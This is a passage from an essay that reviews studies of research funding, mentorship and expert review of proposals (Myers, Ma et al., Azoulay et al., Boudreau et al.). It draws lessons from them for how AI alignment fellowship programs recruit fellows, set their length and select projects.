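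One standard deviation is a small move, as Myers illustrates with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. The possible next projects, spaced a standard deviation apart, are all still in virology: a dengue vaccine trial in the same animals, a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus and a new way of monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

The ecologist would move much further than that, and PIBBSS offers her $3,000 a month. Fellowships can attract people for so little money because applicants already want to change direction. Alignment research also needs less equipment than biomedicine, where a single instrument can cost more than $100,000, and fellows can go home after three months. Myers's price is therefore weak evidence about the people who become fellows.

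This evidence may be more informative about people who never apply. An excellent ecologist who is happy studying lakes would probably not leave for a slightly higher stipend, but she might come if she could bring her own research question. A program that wants people like her has a practical reason to let fellows propose their own questions, even if its organisers think mentors' questions are better on average.

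Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants seemed to be more productive, and that this benefit might outweigh the cost of redirecting them. In the 2018 version, he had judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be quite similar. A mentor with a well-defined question might likewise attract strong researchers who would ignore a vague invitation to think about AI. Myers's estimates could be off in either direction, because the NIH did not choose its subjects at random. If staff picked neglected subjects that scientists disliked for other reasons, some of the reluctance attributed to distance would really be dislike of the subject.

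### What protégés take from their mentors

In "Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields" (2020), Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi studied the mentor's role using records of who had trained whom in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They compared the protégés of scientists who later won a major prize with similar protégés whose mentors had comparable track records but did not win one. Because the training came before the prize, the mentor's fame as a prizewinner could not have attracted better students.

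According to the summary in *Mentorship, memory, and honor*, an article about the neurobiologist Rita Levi-Montalcini, protégés of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, join the National Academy of Sciences or become superstars in their field. The models accounted for 34% to 44% of the variation in protégés' success.

The most important finding for fellowships is that the most successful protégés studied topics of their own and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. Ma and colleagues concluded that good mentors pass on a skill in doing and communicating important research that protégés can use on other subjects. In a fellowship, this would mean that the fellow proposes the question and the mentor teaches the skills the fellow lacks.

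But nobody assigned protégés to stay with their mentors' topics or leave them. The most able ones probably find it easier to leave and would have won more prizes anyway. Former mentors may also nominate their protégés, so prizes may partly reflect personal connections. Most importantly, these scientists usually left their mentors' topics after years of training, which supports becoming independent after an apprenticeship rather than skipping it. A three-month fellowship is hardly long enough for both.

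Many cross-disciplinary fellows have already trained under a supervisor in their home field, so a 2018 study of nearly 19,000 researchers, many of them neuroscientists, may be more relevant to them. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* describes the study's main result, that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to a trainee's success than doctoral supervisors did. Trainees benefited from combining both mentors' ideas. An ecologist who joins an alignment program after her doctorate is in a similar position, except that her two mentors would have much less in common than two neuroscientists.

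In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) followed more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry, and measured success by how many doctoral students each went on to supervise. Scientists who had several supervisors did better than those who had one. Those whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to end up with many students and also more likely to end up with none.

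Shimi was hoping for this pattern of more failures and more great successes, but the doctoral applicants who changed discipline had more failures without more great successes. The results may differ because a mathematician with two very different supervisors can combine their ideas without leaving mathematics, whereas an applicant who changes discipline may give up one body of knowledge before acquiring another. If so, fellows should keep using their home field after they arrive, and a program should worry when a biologist turns into an inexperienced machine-learning engineer. This is only a guess, however, because the two studies measure success in different ways.

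### Longer funding and room to fail

Whoever judges a project also influences which questions people dare to ask, especially if the judgment comes soon. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, supports people rather than projects. It funds them for several years, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. An ordinary NIH grant funds a defined project, has a shorter review cycle and may not be renewed if the project fails.

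The sample was small, with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993, 1994 and 1995, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), which reposts a news article on the work. The economists followed them until 2006 and compared them with similarly accomplished scientists who had NIH funding.

The researchers first estimated how likely each scientist was to receive an HHMI appointment, given their record, and gave more weight to NIH scientists who looked like plausible candidates. They then compared how the two groups changed over time. Suppose that each group produced two highly cited papers per year before the appointments, and that afterwards the HHMI group produced five per year and the NIH group three. The estimated effect would be (5 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 2 papers per year. This method removes any fixed difference between the groups and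 any trend that affects both equally.

Azoulay and colleagues found that the HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into more novel lines of research. They also published more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work, as one would expect of people who take more risks. This counts against the theory that HHMI had just picked scientists who were about to become more successful.

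The comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that HHMI chose more promising scientists, because its selectors may have noticed promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. HHMI scientists also had more time, flexibility and prestige than scientists with the other kind of funding, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these advantages. An organiser who copied only the freedom to choose a topic might therefore get none of the benefit.

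The most obvious thing a short fellowship lacks is time. An HHMI scientist who wasted the first year on a bad idea still had years left, but a year is four times the length of the fellowship. AFFINE copied HHMI's tolerance of failure by requiring no output, but it lasted only a month. MATS decides on extensions soon after the main program ends, so its fellows have a reason to choose questions that will look good within weeks. In the reposted article, Azoulay recommends rewarding "future performance, not performance today", which a program could do by deciding on extensions later or by giving less weight to early results.

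Later evidence on how scientists respond to longer grants is mixed. Economists who asked American professors how they would use hypothetical grants detected no overall effect of grant length on how much risk the professors would take. Tenured professors did choose riskier work when the grant was longer, and larger grants led professors to build on existing work rather than explore. Professors may act differently with real money, but the result for tenured professors makes sense because they can fail without losing their jobs. Most fellows lack that protection, and an extra three months would not give it to them.

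### How experts score new ideas

The best-designed of the five studies is about choosing projects. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school invited ideas for research on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones. The 150 entrants each submitted a proposal, about six pages on average, for one of 12 prizes of $2,500 and a better chance at the seed grants that followed.

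The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists at the school to judge the proposals. Some had published on endocrine disease, some had only written papers with people who had, and others had no connection to it. Each judge scored 15 randomly chosen proposals on a scale of 1 to 10 for their likely impact on patients or research. The judges and the people who wrote the proposals did not know each other's identities, and the judges did not know of one another.

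In ordinary peer review, organisers usually send a proposal to experts on its subject, so a low score from those experts may just mean the proposal is bad. The researchers avoided this problem by assigning proposals to judges at random, so that specialists and non-specialists scored the same proposals. They measured each judge's distance from each proposal by comparing the proposal's medical keywords with those of the judge's own papers.

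Judges gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Scores were about 0.86 points higher in the most distant pairings of judge and proposal than in the closest (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.5). That is about half a standard deviation of the scores after accounting for differences between judges and between proposals. The effect was much the same for senior and junior judges. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more of what could go wrong, and they found no sign that judges were marking down rivals.

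The choice of judges greatly affected how individual proposals ranked. Ranking the 150 proposals using only the judges closest to each one moved a typical proposal about 32 places from its rank under the full set of judges. For comparison, a proposal's position would differ by about 50 places on average between two random rankings.

This bears on the veto, and especially on PIBBSS's founding idea that a mentor's excitement should select projects. An alignment researcher who is excited about rainforests is usually not an ecologist, so they can judge whether an answer would matter for AI but may miss problems in the ecology. The experiment suggests that people in this position score more generously than specialists do, and perhaps too generously. This may partly explain why mentors in the first PIBBSS cohort were initially keen on projects that later disappointed them. An organiser could easily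 guard against this by asking a second ecologist to read the proposal before the fellow starts.

Novelty had a separate effect on scores. The researchers measured it as the share of keyword pairs in a proposal that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores, and moderate novelty did not lower them. But judges gave clearly lower scores to the most novel fifth of proposals. A linear model predicts that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel one, although a straight line fits the pattern poorly.

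The evidence for this is weaker than for distance, because researchers can't randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else about it the same. They controlled for the authors' publication records, the subject and the length of the proposal, among other things, which left 689 pairings of a judge and a proposal. They could not rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average. They also never learned which proposals would have led to good research, so the experiment measures a tendency to mark novelty down but can't show that the judges were wrong to do so.

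Specialists and non-specialists marked down novel proposals to about the same extent. A program therefore can't expect to fix this bias by replacing alignment mentors with generalists, or by adding more judges and averaging their scores. Judges also didn't disagree more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones, so a strange idea that most people dislike can't be counted on to have a few passionate supporters.

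A program that needs only one willing mentor for each project might still do better than a committee. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that 14 mentors, as many as PIBBSS had in 2022, score each project independently. An ordinary project gets 5.7 on average, the average in the experiment, and a very novel one gets 4.7. Scores follow a bell curve around these averages, with a standard deviation of 1.7. A mentor offers to supervise any project they score at 8 or above.

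Each mentor then has about a 9% chance of wanting the ordinary project and a 2.6% chance of wanting the novel one. The chance that at least one of the 14 wants it is 72% for the ordinary project and 31% for the novel one. If a committee instead accepted every project with an average score of at least 5.2, the chances of acceptance would be 86% and 14%. Requiring only one interested mentor more than doubles the novel project's chance, but it is still less than half the ordinary project's. The gain would be smaller if the mentors thought alike, because a project that failed to excite one of them would probably fail to excite the rest.

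Real mentors also know whom they are choosing. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with Li's study of NIH committees, whose members discuss applications openly and know who wrote them. Applications that cited a committee member's work were more likely to win funding, and the committees were also better at telling good applications from bad. Experts, who were harsh in the blind experiment, may therefore favour applicants who can signal that they belong. PIBBSS develops proposals with applicants over several interviews, which is closer to the NIH committees than to a blind competition. An applicant who mentions the mentor's posts may do better than one who has an equally good idea but doesn't know who the mentor is.

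The judges in the experiment were all medical researchers, so even those working furthest from a proposal's topic were much closer to it than an alignment researcher is to lake ecology. In *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), a newer experiment on a problem that needs several disciplines, 354 people evaluated 101 designs for a robotic arm in a NASA competition. Those whose expertise spanned several of the relevant fields scored the designs differently from specialists. Few people have expertise in both ecology and alignment, but former fellows might, and a program could ask them to help choose the next cohort's projects.

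Boudreau and colleagues suggest warning judges about their tendencies and showing them a measure of each proposal's novelty. A fellowship program could easily warn mentors, but measuring novelty would be harder because alignment has nothing like the standard keywords that librarians assign to medical papers. The program would have to ask people from several fields whether they had seen the idea before.
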